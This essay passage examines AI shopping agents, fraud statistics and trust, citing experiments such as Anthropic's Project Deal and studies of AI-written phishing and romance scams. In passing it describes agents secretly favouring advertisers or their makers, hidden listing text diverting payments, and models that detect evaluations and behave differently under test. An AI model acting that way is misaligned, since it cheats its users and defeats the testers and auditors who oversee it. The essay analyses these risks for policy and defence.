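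Better AI models should make fewer mistakes and resist more attempts at manipulation. But greater capability does not make an agent loyal, and a more capable agent may also be better at steering its user. Disloyalty is also harder to notice than a mistake or a theft. A buyer will see a cracked lens when the parcel arrives and a theft on the bank statement. But if the agent chose a $108 camera over an identical one at $100, the buyer gets a working camera and may never learn about the cheaper one.

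### Whose agent it is

People had reason to doubt their agents' loyalty long before software agents existed. Suppose an estate agent earns a 2% commission, and waiting another month would raise the price of a house by $10,000. The owner would keep $9,800 and the agent only $200, so the agent may recommend accepting today's offer. The owner knows less about the market and cannot easily tell whether this is good advice. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. It arises when an agent acts for someone else, the principal, but has different interests and knows things the principal does not. The principal can watch the agent more closely, tie the agent's pay to results or threaten to hire someone else, but each of these takes money or effort and none works perfectly.

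An AI agent earns no wage, so its user cannot offer it a bonus for loyalty. Its behaviour depends on the training and instructions a company gave it. Hadfield and Koh point out that machine learning routinely leaves an agent's goals opaque. Even a company that wants a loyal agent may have trouble confirming that it has one.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for parties whose interests an agent may serve without its user's knowledge, such as advertisers, the developer and the platform that supplies the agent. Advertisers now pay websites for human attention. If agents do the browsing, that attention disappears, and Stocker and Lehr expect advertisers to spend some of the money on influencing the agents instead.

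A small favour to a shadow principal can greatly reduce the user's protection. Suppose a shop pays $2 less in fees when customers use a bank transfer instead of a card, and shares the saving with the agent's maker. The price is the same either way, so the buyer sees no reason to object. But a buyer who pays by bank transfer loses the right to dispute a card charge, and so needs 77% of sellers to be honest, up from 25% with a card.

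Stocker and Lehr argue from theory and from experience with search engines and social media, so they don't show how often AI agents are disloyal. A company that makes its money from subscriptions also has a good reason to keep its agent loyal, because users who caught it taking commissions might leave. That reason is weaker if users are unlikely to find out.

### Wants that people discover by shopping

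Even a perfectly loyal agent needs to know what its user wants. *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions* (Kiesling, 2026) summarises a paper by Kiesling, Brennan McDavid and David Chassin, which argues that people often do not know what they want in advance and find out partly by seeing the results of their choices. The argument builds on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 point that no single mind can gather all the scattered, often unspoken knowledge that an economy depends on.

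Kiesling's example is a household whose agent buys electricity, charges the car and adjusts the heating overnight. If the family told it to save money, they might discover only on a cold morning that they would rather pay another dollar for a warm kitchen. Similarly, someone who wants a camera with the best picture quality may pick up a heavy one in a shop and realise that they would never carry it. An agent asked for the best picture quality would follow the request exactly and buy a camera that the person never uses.

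Kiesling and co-authors therefore treat delegation as a loop in which people give instructions, see what happens and revise them. This works well for frequent purchases such as electricity, but poorly for rare ones such as a house. Agents could help by showing users a few different options before buying, though reviewing them would take some of the time the agents were meant to save. Kiesling notes that constant oversight defeats the purpose of delegating, but a lack of it leaves people vulnerable.

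### A market run by agents for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one of the few experiments in which agents traded real belongings on people's behalf. In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, what prices they wanted and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's messaging system. The employees could not step in or approve a purchase.

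The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. Participants did not know about this difference, and they learned only after the final survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, in which they would have to hand over their goods.

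The agents in the real market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One participant's agent bought them a snowboard identical to one they already owned. The agent had matched their taste but bought something they didn't need, which fits Kiesling's argument that short instructions leave a lot out.

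Anthropic compared the models on 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the two mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

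Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After accounting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect of the instruction on prices or on the chance of a sale, so users may have had little power to make up for a weaker model.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Complaints from both sides could cancel out in these averages, but other questions gave similar results. Opus users were only slightly more satisfied with their deals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce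 a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

These participants had more information than most customers would. They saw how they had done in all four markets, whereas an ordinary user sees only the deal their agent made.

The experiment is weak evidence about fraud between strangers, because the participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap items with colleagues they would have to face afterwards. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the stronger model, but the random assignment makes the price differences hard to dismiss.

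### Why an unnoticed loss matters

Ratings, lost business and legal claims restrain cheating only if someone notices it. Haiku was worse at bargaining, not disloyal, but users would have much the same evidence if a company secretly took $2.45 from every purchase.

Suppose the prices of comparable items typically vary by $15 around a fair price, and an agent overpays by $2.45 each time. After 20 purchases, luck alone would typically shift the user's average by about $3.35, enough to hide the overpayment. To see it clearly, the user would need nearly 150 purchases and a reliable idea of the fair price for each item.

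If users cannot tell a good agent from a poor one, they will not pay much extra for a good one, and companies will have less reason to provide it. This is Akerlof's lemons problem, with agents in place of used cars. The problem could also widen inequality. Stocker and Lehr expect people and firms with more money, data and skill to get better agents, and people who lose out as a result may not know it.

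### How much people delegate now

So far, people use AI more for advice than for buying. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports on European research that found people were comfortable with AI advice but mostly not ready to let an agent control their money. *Agentic Payments*, a study by the British bank NatWest, concludes that customers want reassurance as well as convenience.

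OpenAI has scaled back checkout inside ChatGPT, so people find products there but pay in a shop's or partner's app, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. The analyst quoted in the article blames a lack of trust and inconsistent product data. If shops describe their stock badly, agents will struggle to buy the right thing, even for people who trust the agents.

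Use of AI agents is growing from a low base. The British retailer John Lewis said the share of its searches coming from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). These figures do not measure delegated purchases, because a person may still pay after an agent searches.

The same article reports that six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, ASB Bank and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) warned in September 2026 that customers were enthusiastic about shopping with agents, but that the technology was moving faster than standards and consumer protections. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," they wrote. They also worried that agents might type card details directly into websites or steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want sellers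 and banks to know when an agent is involved, and they want more openness about how agents make decisions.

Banks have a financial interest in keeping agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Customers would gain at the banks' expense, so a bank that keeps agents out may be protecting its customers from theft, protecting its own cheap deposits, or both.

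### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

In late 2026, several large American banks told customers who use AI agents that they would be responsible if an agent made a mistake or was hacked (Collins, 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*). Citibank's new terms treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, according to a Korean news report (송, 2026, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임*). This matters because a customer who reports a theft is usually claiming that someone else made the payment. California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers (PYMNTS, 2026, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*).

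A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) explains. If a customer complains about a $900 camera, the bank cannot tell whether the agent went over its limit or the customer changed their mind. Six banks therefore want a record that an auditor can check, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). The record would cover what the customer asked for, what authority they gave, and what happened before and after payment.

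With such a record, losses could go to whoever was best placed to prevent them:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it | What the record would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer typed a limit of $1,100 instead of $110 | The buyer | The limit the buyer approved |
| The agent ordered the wrong model | The agent's maker | The request and the order |
| Hidden text in a listing diverted the payment | The agent's maker and the site that showed the listing | The listing as the agent received it |
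| The seller sent a brick | The seller | Evidence of what was in the parcel |

Putting every loss on one party has drawbacks. If customers always pay, the companies that make agents have less reason to prevent mistakes, and cautious people will not delegate. If banks always pay, they will cover faults in software they neither chose nor built, and they may block it. Albu reports that Bank of America is already limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable, and that it wants a person to approve any money leaving an account. The companies that make agents can do the most about faulty ones, but a small company may not have the money to compensate thousands of customers at once.

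Retailers face the same uncertainty. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* draws on a survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at British online retailers. The managers believed agents were already buying from their sites. Most were preparing for this, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

### What people can do with one agent that they cannot do with a thousand strangers

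Moving trust from sellers to an agent could still be a great improvement. Someone who buys from 1,000 strangers has to judge each of them, usually with little evidence. If one agent makes all the purchases, the buyer has to judge only the agent, and can share that work with its other users.

Testers can send the agent on practice errands, which nobody can do with a stranger they will meet only once. If it completes 68 errands without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 4.3% of the time. That is reliable enough for the buyer who capped spending at $110, but testers would need about 1,800 errands without a failure for the buyer who gave it access to $3,000. That is far too many for one customer to run but easy for a testing firm, since agents can shop in simulated markets.

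Testers can also find losses that no single user would notice. They could give an agent the same shopping task twice, with a seller paying commission to the agent's maker only the second time, and see whether the agent's choice changes. In the earlier example, chance would typically shift the average price over 1,000 purchases by only about 47 cents, so an overpayment of $2.45 would be obvious.

An insurer could cover the failures that remain. Suppose 10,000 people each make 100 purchases a year through the same agent, and one purchase in 1,000 fails and costs $100. The total loss is about $100,000 a year, so the insurer could fully cover each user for $10 a year plus its own costs. A buyer dealing directly with strangers would find similar cover harder to get, because the insurer would know much less about each seller.

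Test results are useful only if the agent that later does the shopping is the same one that passed the tests. An update to its model could make it worse, so someone would have to retest it after every important change. The agent must also behave the same way when it is not being tested, which is hard to guarantee because some models can detect an evaluation. Auditors could compare the test results with records of real purchases, provided the agent's maker cannot edit those records.

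The testers need to be independent of the agent's maker and agree on what to measure. Stocker and Lehr argue that governing these markets depends on systems that can detect misaligned agents and evaluate the bargains those agents make. Such systems are at an early stage. The agenda for a November 2026 meeting of regulators and companies, described in GFTN's *Agentic commerce pathways to closing the trust gap*, still included the question of what to test before trusting an agent with transactions. Tests also cannot show whether an agent will satisfy a wish its user has not yet discovered, so users would still need to be able to return goods and change their instructions.

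Insurance at $10 works only if failures are mostly unrelated, but copies of one agent tend to fail together. If one flaw cost each of the 10,000 users $100 on the same day, the insurer would owe $1 million, ten times what it expected to pay in a year. It would need large reserves or a way to stop the agent quickly. Spending limits would help too, because they cap each user's loss even before anyone finds the flaw.

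Finally, users must be able to stop using an agent that does badly in tests. The six banks want customers to be free to choose their AI shopping services, and want different systems to work together. But if a bank or marketplace allows only its own agent, a customer who learns that the agent favours its owner's products can switch only by leaving the bank or marketplace too.

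## What fraud data show about AI

The argument for corrosion predicts that AI will make cheating much more common. If it already has, fraud statistics should show the increase, though agencies collect most of these statistics for other purposes.

### How much reported fraud involves AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers 1,008,597 complaints of online crime filed with the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Of these complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the reported losses.

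The average loss was about $40,000 for AI-related complaints, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. About two-thirds of the difference arises because AI-related complaints are more likely to concern investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. If AI-related investment scams had cost the average for all investment scams, and other AI-related crimes the average for all other crimes, the AI-related average would still have been about $33,600.

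| Crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from this crime | Average AI-related loss | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and similar scams | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
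| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% | $18,200 | $14,700 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% | $27,200 | $24,600 |
| Goods not delivered or not paid for | 609 | $3.7m | 0.7% | $6,100 | $8,900 |

Investment scams make up 71% of AI-related losses. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and tells a company where to send money. The average AI-related loss for this crime is high, but it is based on only 135 complaints, so a few large thefts could explain it. In romance scams, where a chatbot that can keep chatting without a break ought to be useful, the average AI-related loss is below the overall average. The breakdown by crime covers 89% of AI-related losses but only 60% of AI-related complaints.

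The count of AI-related complaints could be too low, because someone who exchanged messages with an AI model for months may never have suspected it. It could also be too high, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI. A victim who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" would count even if a person with a script ran the whole scam.

The FBI reports that investment scams took more than $8 billion in total, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the figures would look the same even if most of these scams did not use AI.

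The FBI has no comparable AI figures for earlier years. In Britain, the City of London Police reported that cases in which victims named AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and losses from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Some of this increase may come from victims becoming more likely to suspect AI. The £9.6 million is less than 1% of the £1.28 billion that British payment fraud cost in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from banks and card companies.

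### Whether fraud grew faster after chatbots arrived

Reported losses in the United States grew fastest, in percentage terms, in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | | |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | 64% | $2.7bn |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | 49% | $3.4bn |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | 21% | $2.2bn |
| 2024 | $16.6bn | 33% | $4.1bn |
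| 2025 | $20.9bn | 26% | $4.3bn |

In dollars, however, the two largest increases came in 2024 and 2025. The earlier growth also had separate causes, such as the pandemic, when people shopped and socialised more online. Cryptocurrency has aided fraud throughout, because it lets criminals move money quickly and victims can rarely reverse a payment. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in losses in 2025, more than half the total.

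Even if all the losses that victims linked to AI in 2025 were new that year and would not have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the year's increase in fraud losses. The data cannot rule out that AI caused the whole increase, but that would mean victims recognised its role in only about a fifth of the money they lost to it.

Most of the growth in total losses came from larger losses per complaint rather than more complaints. Complaints rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss roughly quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,699. If AI had mainly helped criminals send more messages, complaints should have grown faster. AI could still have helped criminals take more from each victim by keeping up the long conversations that investment scams need.

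The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects its own reports from American consumers, recorded losses of $15.9 billion in 2025. Some victims report to both agencies and many to neither, so adding the two totals would not give a national figure. People aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion of losses to the FTC in 2024, but the agency estimated their actual losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on how many victims did not report.

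Changes in reporting can also look like changes in crime. If victims reported 10% of their losses one year and 13% the next, recorded losses would rise by 30% without any extra fraud.

### Dishonest sellers and impersonators

Little of this money went to people like the camera seller. Complaints about goods that never arrived, or that the buyer never paid for, accounted for $503 million, or 2.4%, of the FBI total. Only about 1% of those complaints mentioned AI.

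Investment scams, at $8.6 billion, are closer to the dishonest broker in Zak and Knack's model. In impersonation scams, the victim may be right to trust their bank or employer and wrong only about who is calling. These scams give people good reason to doubt phone calls and emails, but not to doubt that an ordinary seller will send a camera.

British data separate these kinds of fraud. British banks call it authorised push payment fraud when a criminal tricks someone into sending money. UK Finance divides it into cases where the criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, usually by impersonation, and cases where the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be dishonest.

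| Year | Impersonation and diverted payments | Dishonest payees | Purchase scams (included in dishonest payees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £201m | £51m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m | £64m |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m | £67m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m | £86m |
| 2024 | £160m | £324m | £99m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m | £118m |

Impersonation fraud has fallen, even though voice cloning should help impersonators most. Between 2021 and 2025, losses to criminals posing as the police or a bank fell from £137.3 million to £55.5 million, and cases in which someone posed as a company's chief executive fell from 461 to 197. Fraud in telephone banking, where criminals could also use a cloned voice, fell to its lowest level on record, though fewer customers now bank by phone.

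UK Finance gives much of the credit to public warnings and to messages shown to customers as they make a payment. British banks also check whether the name a customer enters matches the account. This check works however convincing a caller sounds, but it doesn't stop a seller who takes payment for a camera into their own account and never sends the camera. That may be one reason criminals have moved towards such scams.

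In the United States, by contrast, losses to government impersonators among people aged 60 and over rose from $208 million in 2024 to $413 million in 2025, according to the FBI. Criminals can use the same AI models in both countries, so the difference probably reflects payment systems, public warnings and the way each country collects its data. Neither trend shows what would have happened without AI, and British impersonation losses might have fallen even further.

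Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that British losses to authorised fraud rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, fell 2%. Authorised cases rose 25% to 138,345. About 69% were purchase scams, which cost £66 million.

Total losses rose by 8%, but the rise would be only 5% measured from the £629.3 million that UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) gave for the first half of 2025. UK Finance has probably since revised that figure, so small changes from year to year deserve little weight.

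*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for that period. Identity fraud and stolen accounts drove the increase. Impersonation may therefore be growing where the banks' figures on authorised payments do not cover it.

### Fraud as a share of spending

Fraud totals can rise because people spend more online, so the rate of fraud is a better guide to the chance of being cheated. According to UK Finance, payment card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 of spending in 2016 to 6.0p in 2022 and 5.7p in 2025. By this measure, card payments did not become more dangerous during three years in which chatbots were widely available.

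The number of card frauds rose from 2.7 million in 2022 to 3.8 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from about £204 to £158. UK Finance describes criminals tricking customers into revealing the one-time codes that approve a payment. Cheap, automated persuasion would produce more frauds for smaller sums, but so would banks getting better at stopping large thefts. We can't tell from these data which explanation is correct.

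Other rates show no surge either. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose to about €4.2 billion in 2024 but stayed at roughly 0.002% of the value of all payments. That value includes huge transfers between companies, so the rate for a shopper could be much higher. In Britain, banks say that fraud on payments made directly from bank accounts through other companies' apps is growing broadly in line with the number of such payments (Open Banking, 2026), though this is informal feedback rather than measurement.

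None of these rates measures how often sellers cheat. Card fraud mostly involves stolen card details, and the seller is often also a victim. Calculating a rate for purchase scams would require the number of payments people make to unfamiliar sellers, which UK Finance does not publish.

Fraud rates can also lag behind criminals' methods. Victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise what has happened, and UK Finance records the loss only when someone confirms the fraud. Some scams that began with the help of AI in 2025 will not appear in its figures until later.

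### Experiments on AI-assisted deception

Unlike crime statistics, experiments let researchers know which messages came from AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) studied scams in which a criminal befriends someone online and later persuades them to invest. The researchers interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and concluded that 87% of the work consisted of structured conversations that AI could take over.

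The researchers then had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with a human partner and an AI one. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers agreed to 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the humans', and they trusted the AI more. The sample was small, and installing an app feels much less risky than handing over savings, but the result suggests that AI can do the slow work of building trust in the scam at least as well as a person.

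Voice clones are also convincing. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners took a clone and the real voice to be the same person about 80% of the time. They identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Listeners in an experiment know that some voices may be fake, but a parent who gets a call from a crying child may not consider that possibility.

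Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 volunteers. These emails try to make the reader click a harmful link. An AI system searched for information about each person and wrote them a tailored email. Of those who received one, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The AI models in all three studies are now at least a year old, so current ones are probably at least as persuasive.

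The phishing study suggests that cost matters more than skill. Suppose one in 1,000 people who receive a tailored message loses $400 to the sender. Each message brings in 40 cents on average. If a person takes ten minutes to write each one, and that time costs $1, the scam loses money. If AI writes it for two cents, the scam makes 38 cents a message, and fraudsters can profit from targeting people who weren't worth the effort before.

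Losses need not rise as fast as the number of messages, because fraudsters still need accounts to receive the money. In 2025, British banks disrupted 12,438 money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. AI also saves less where labour is already cheap. The FBI reports that the gangs behind most cryptocurrency investment scams force victims of human trafficking to do the work.

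### How well the defences work

Banks also use AI, and they are stopping more fraud than we would expect if the corrosion argument were right. UK Finance estimates that banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal through unauthorised payments in 2025. Attempted card fraud rose by 26% between 2022 and 2025, from £1.53 billion to £1.93 billion, and banks blocked about nine-tenths of the increase.

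These figures do not show how much AI contributed to preventing fraud. They combine fraud stopped by software, passcodes and bank staff, and banks decide what counts as a prevented fraud. Companies that sell fraud detection also have an interest in describing a growing threat. In a foreword to the same report, two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describe a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025 and warn that criminals use AI to expand their attacks. The report's statistics do not record whether criminals used AI.

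The bank figures also leave out false alarms. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of frauds but wrongly stops 1% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it stops 90 frauds and 999 honest payments, so more than nine in ten of the payments it stops are honest. To stop fewer honest payments, a bank has to let more fraud through.

Detection works better on some scams than others. In Heiding and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised more than 90% of phishing emails and raised few false alarms. Gressel and colleagues found that the commercial safety filters they tested flagged none of their romance-scam conversations. A phishing email contains the harmful link, but most messages in a romance scam are friendly and harmless. Sharing information may help more. UK Finance reports that, in a trial with a large online platform, shared intelligence increased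 the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%.

Refunds have protected British buyers more clearly than detection has. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most individuals and very small businesses that fall for authorised payment fraud within Britain, up to £85,000. The effect on purchase scams is large:

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 84,292 | 166,798 | 175,809 |
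| Amount stolen | £51.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Amount returned to victims | £14.6m | £60.7m | £91.8m |
| Loss left with victims | £36.5m | £38.0m | £26.3m |

Criminals stole more than twice as much through purchase scams in 2025 as in 2020, but victims lost less after refunds. Suppose a buyer pays £500 by bank transfer for a camera worth £650 to them. Without refunds, the purchase is worth the risk only if the buyer thinks the seller is at least 77% likely to deliver. If the buyer could expect to get back 78% of any loss, the average for purchase scams in 2025, that threshold would fall to 42%. Refunds help less with cheap goods, because the rules let banks deduct up to £100 from a claim.

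UK Finance objects that refunds do not stop fraud and that the stolen money still reaches organised criminals. Its members pay for the refunds, and it wants technology companies to share the cost. It also wants the law to require marketplaces to verify sellers and protect payments, which would address fraud before anyone loses money.

This protection may not extend to people who shop through AI agents. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes how fraudsters set up copies of the shoe brand Russell & Bromley's website after the brand closed it in 2026. ChatGPT included some of these copies in its answers to shoppers. Those shoppers could still look at the site before paying, but an agent with permission to pay might send the money itself.

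The British refund rules define a scam as deceiving "a consumer", and RUSI points out that they do not address cases where a fraudster deceives the consumer's software instead. The separate rules on unauthorised payments may not cover the loss either, because a bank could argue that the customer authorised the agent to pay. A buyer who delegates to an agent could therefore lose a refund they would have received had they made the same mistake themselves.

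### How far the chance of meeting an honest seller has fallen

The British figures allow a rough estimate of warranted trust in sellers. Britain has about 55 million adults, so banks recorded about one purchase scam for every 310 adults in 2025. If each adult made only one payment a year to an unfamiliar seller, and banks heard about only a tenth of the scams, then about 3.2% of those payments went to a cheat in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2020. Warranted trust would therefore have fallen from 98.5% to 96.8%. Both assumptions are meant to be pessimistic.

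That is a real fall, but the buyer of the $100 camera needs only 77% of sellers to be honest. The buyer's average gain would drop from about $28 to $26. It is also unclear how much of the fall AI caused. Purchase scams rose by 34% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, but by only 7% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, while AI models became far more capable.

Some deals can be much riskier than the average. UK Finance says fraudsters often persuade buyers to pay by bank transfer instead of through a platform's secure payment system. Suppose 30 of 1,000 camera sellers are fraudsters, and all 30 ask for a bank transfer, as do 5% of the honest sellers. Then 97% of sellers are honest, but only about 62% of those who ask for a transfer are. The buyer should refuse to pay by transfer unless a refund is likely, but can keep buying from the other sellers.

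## How enforcement and fraud change people's trust in one another

Even on pessimistic assumptions, about 97% of British payments to unfamiliar sellers go to honest ones. AI agents could change that figure by changing how people behave. Some sellers who now deal honestly out of principle might stop doing so if software policed every sale, and buyers who keep hearing about scams might decide that most strangers are crooks. Such changes would also affect families, firms and politics, where people rely on each other's honesty and seldom have escrow or refunds.

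### Why half-effective enforcement can reward cheats

Rules, monitoring or payment can reduce voluntary honesty or trust, which is called crowding out, or increase it, which is called crowding in. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) argue in *More Order with Less Law* that enforcement can have either effect, depending on how often it works.

In their game, the first player can offer the second a contract or leave both with 50 cents. If the second player keeps the contract, each gets $1.50. If the second player breaks it, a randomly drawn card determines whether a court intervenes. If it does, the first player still gets $1.50, and the second gets $1.20 after paying for the trial. If it doesn't, the second player gets $2.50 and the first gets 20 cents.

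| Chance that the court steps in | First player's average from dealing with a certain cheat | The cheat's average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.33 | $2.37 |
| 50% | $0.85 | $1.85 |
| 90% | $1.37 | $1.33 |

When the court rarely steps in, dealing with a cheat is worse than staying out, so first players look for honest partners and honest people get the contracts. When the court steps in 50% of the time, dealing even with someone who is sure to cheat is better than staying out. First players then stop looking for honest partners, and cheats earn $1.85 while honest people earn $1.50. At 90%, cheating is no longer profitable, so everyone performs and honest people have no advantage or disadvantage. If people gradually adopt whichever attitude earns more, honesty will spread under weak enforcement and decline under middling enforcement (between 23% and 77% with these payoffs).

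The researchers tested this with 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard, most of whom changed partners every round. For three rounds, the chance of enforcement was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group. It was then 10% for everyone for six more rounds. Because the incentives were the same in those last six rounds, any difference between the groups should reflect their earlier experience.

In the first three rounds, 93% of first players offered a contract when the chance of enforcement was 50%, but second players kept only 32% of those contracts. When the chance was 90%, every first player offered a contract and second players kept 86% of them. At 10%, first players offered contracts about half the time, and second players kept about half of them. All the groups that changed partners then played six rounds at 10%, and the share of contracts kept rose from 41% in the first of these rounds to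 77% in the last.

The effect of earlier experience was less consistent. This table, calculated from the published results, gives the share of contracts that second players kept over the last six rounds:

| Chance of enforcement in the first three rounds | Berkeley | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 88% |
| 90% | 52% | Not tested |

The Berkeley results fit the theory well, but the Harvard results show the opposite pattern. A regression on both universities' data supports crowding out, but only five groups changed partners, and the members of each group influenced one another. The first players also could not tell which partners were honest, whereas in the theory, honest people prosper because others recognise them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that honesty can grow under weak enforcement than that middling enforcement destroys it.

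If the theory is right, AI agents that raised the chance of catching a cheat from 10% to 50% could put honest sellers at a disadvantage, but only if protected buyers stopped choosing carefully. People may stop because checking takes effort, as protected buyers on Eachnet seem to have done. An agent could keep comparing sellers' records even when a refund would cover the loss, so honest sellers would still get more business.

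### Control as a sign of distrust

People may also resent control. In an experiment Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2006, a worker received 120 points and could give up any number of them. The employer received two points for each one given up, and could either require at least 10 or leave the choice to the worker. Workers gave up 23 points on average when the employer left it to them, but only 17.5 when the employer set the minimum. Many took the requirement as a sign of distrust. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, some workers again gave less under control, but the reduction was usually too small to make control unprofitable.

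Another harm may appear only when the protection ends. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a 2002 experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan. The first player could keep $8 or hand it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20. The first player stood to gain or lose $4 by handing over the money, so required trust was 50%.

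In an experiment by Malhotra and Murnighan, some first players learned in each of the first two rounds that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and all of them handed over the money. In the third round, they learned that the partner had rejected the contract, and only about 40% handed it over. In pairs that never had contracts, about 86% of first players trusted their partner at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan argue that people credit the contract for their partner's good behaviour, so they never learn whether the partner is trustworthy. But a partner who turns down a contract also gives people a new reason to be suspicious.

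In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara (2015) avoided this problem by moving people to a new market. Over several days, 101 students hired online "agents" that were really computer programs and always did good work. Some students had contracts that would fine a bad agent 90% of the time. Some could see ratings, some dealt with the same agent every time, and the rest had no protection. After eight deals, Kuwabara told the students that their market had no new agents, so they would have to hire strangers in a market without protection.

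Students with contracts had trusted their agents almost completely, but in the new market they trusted strangers less than students who had never had protection did. Students who had used ratings trusted strangers more than this unprotected group did, buying about 1.6 more hours of work out of a possible 10. Those who had dealt with only one agent were no more trusting than the unprotected group.

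The larger fall after contracts could have been due to the larger change in risk. Kuwabara therefore ran another version with weaker contracts, which produced about as much trust as ratings while both were in force. Students who had used ratings still trusted strangers more afterwards than those who had used contracts. In a survey a day or two later, they also scored higher for trust in people in general, at 5.0 out of 7 compared with 4.1. When students played the agents' side, those who had worked under ratings also remained more honest than those who had worked under contracts.

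Kuwabara suggests that ratings leave people with a moderate risk, so they can see that their trust was justified. In the camera market, a guarantee that always pays is more like Kuwabara's contracts, because the buyer never finds out whether they were right to trust the seller. But the students met only honest partners and made just a few deals after losing their protection. Ratings that sellers had bought or inflated would probably encourage less trust.

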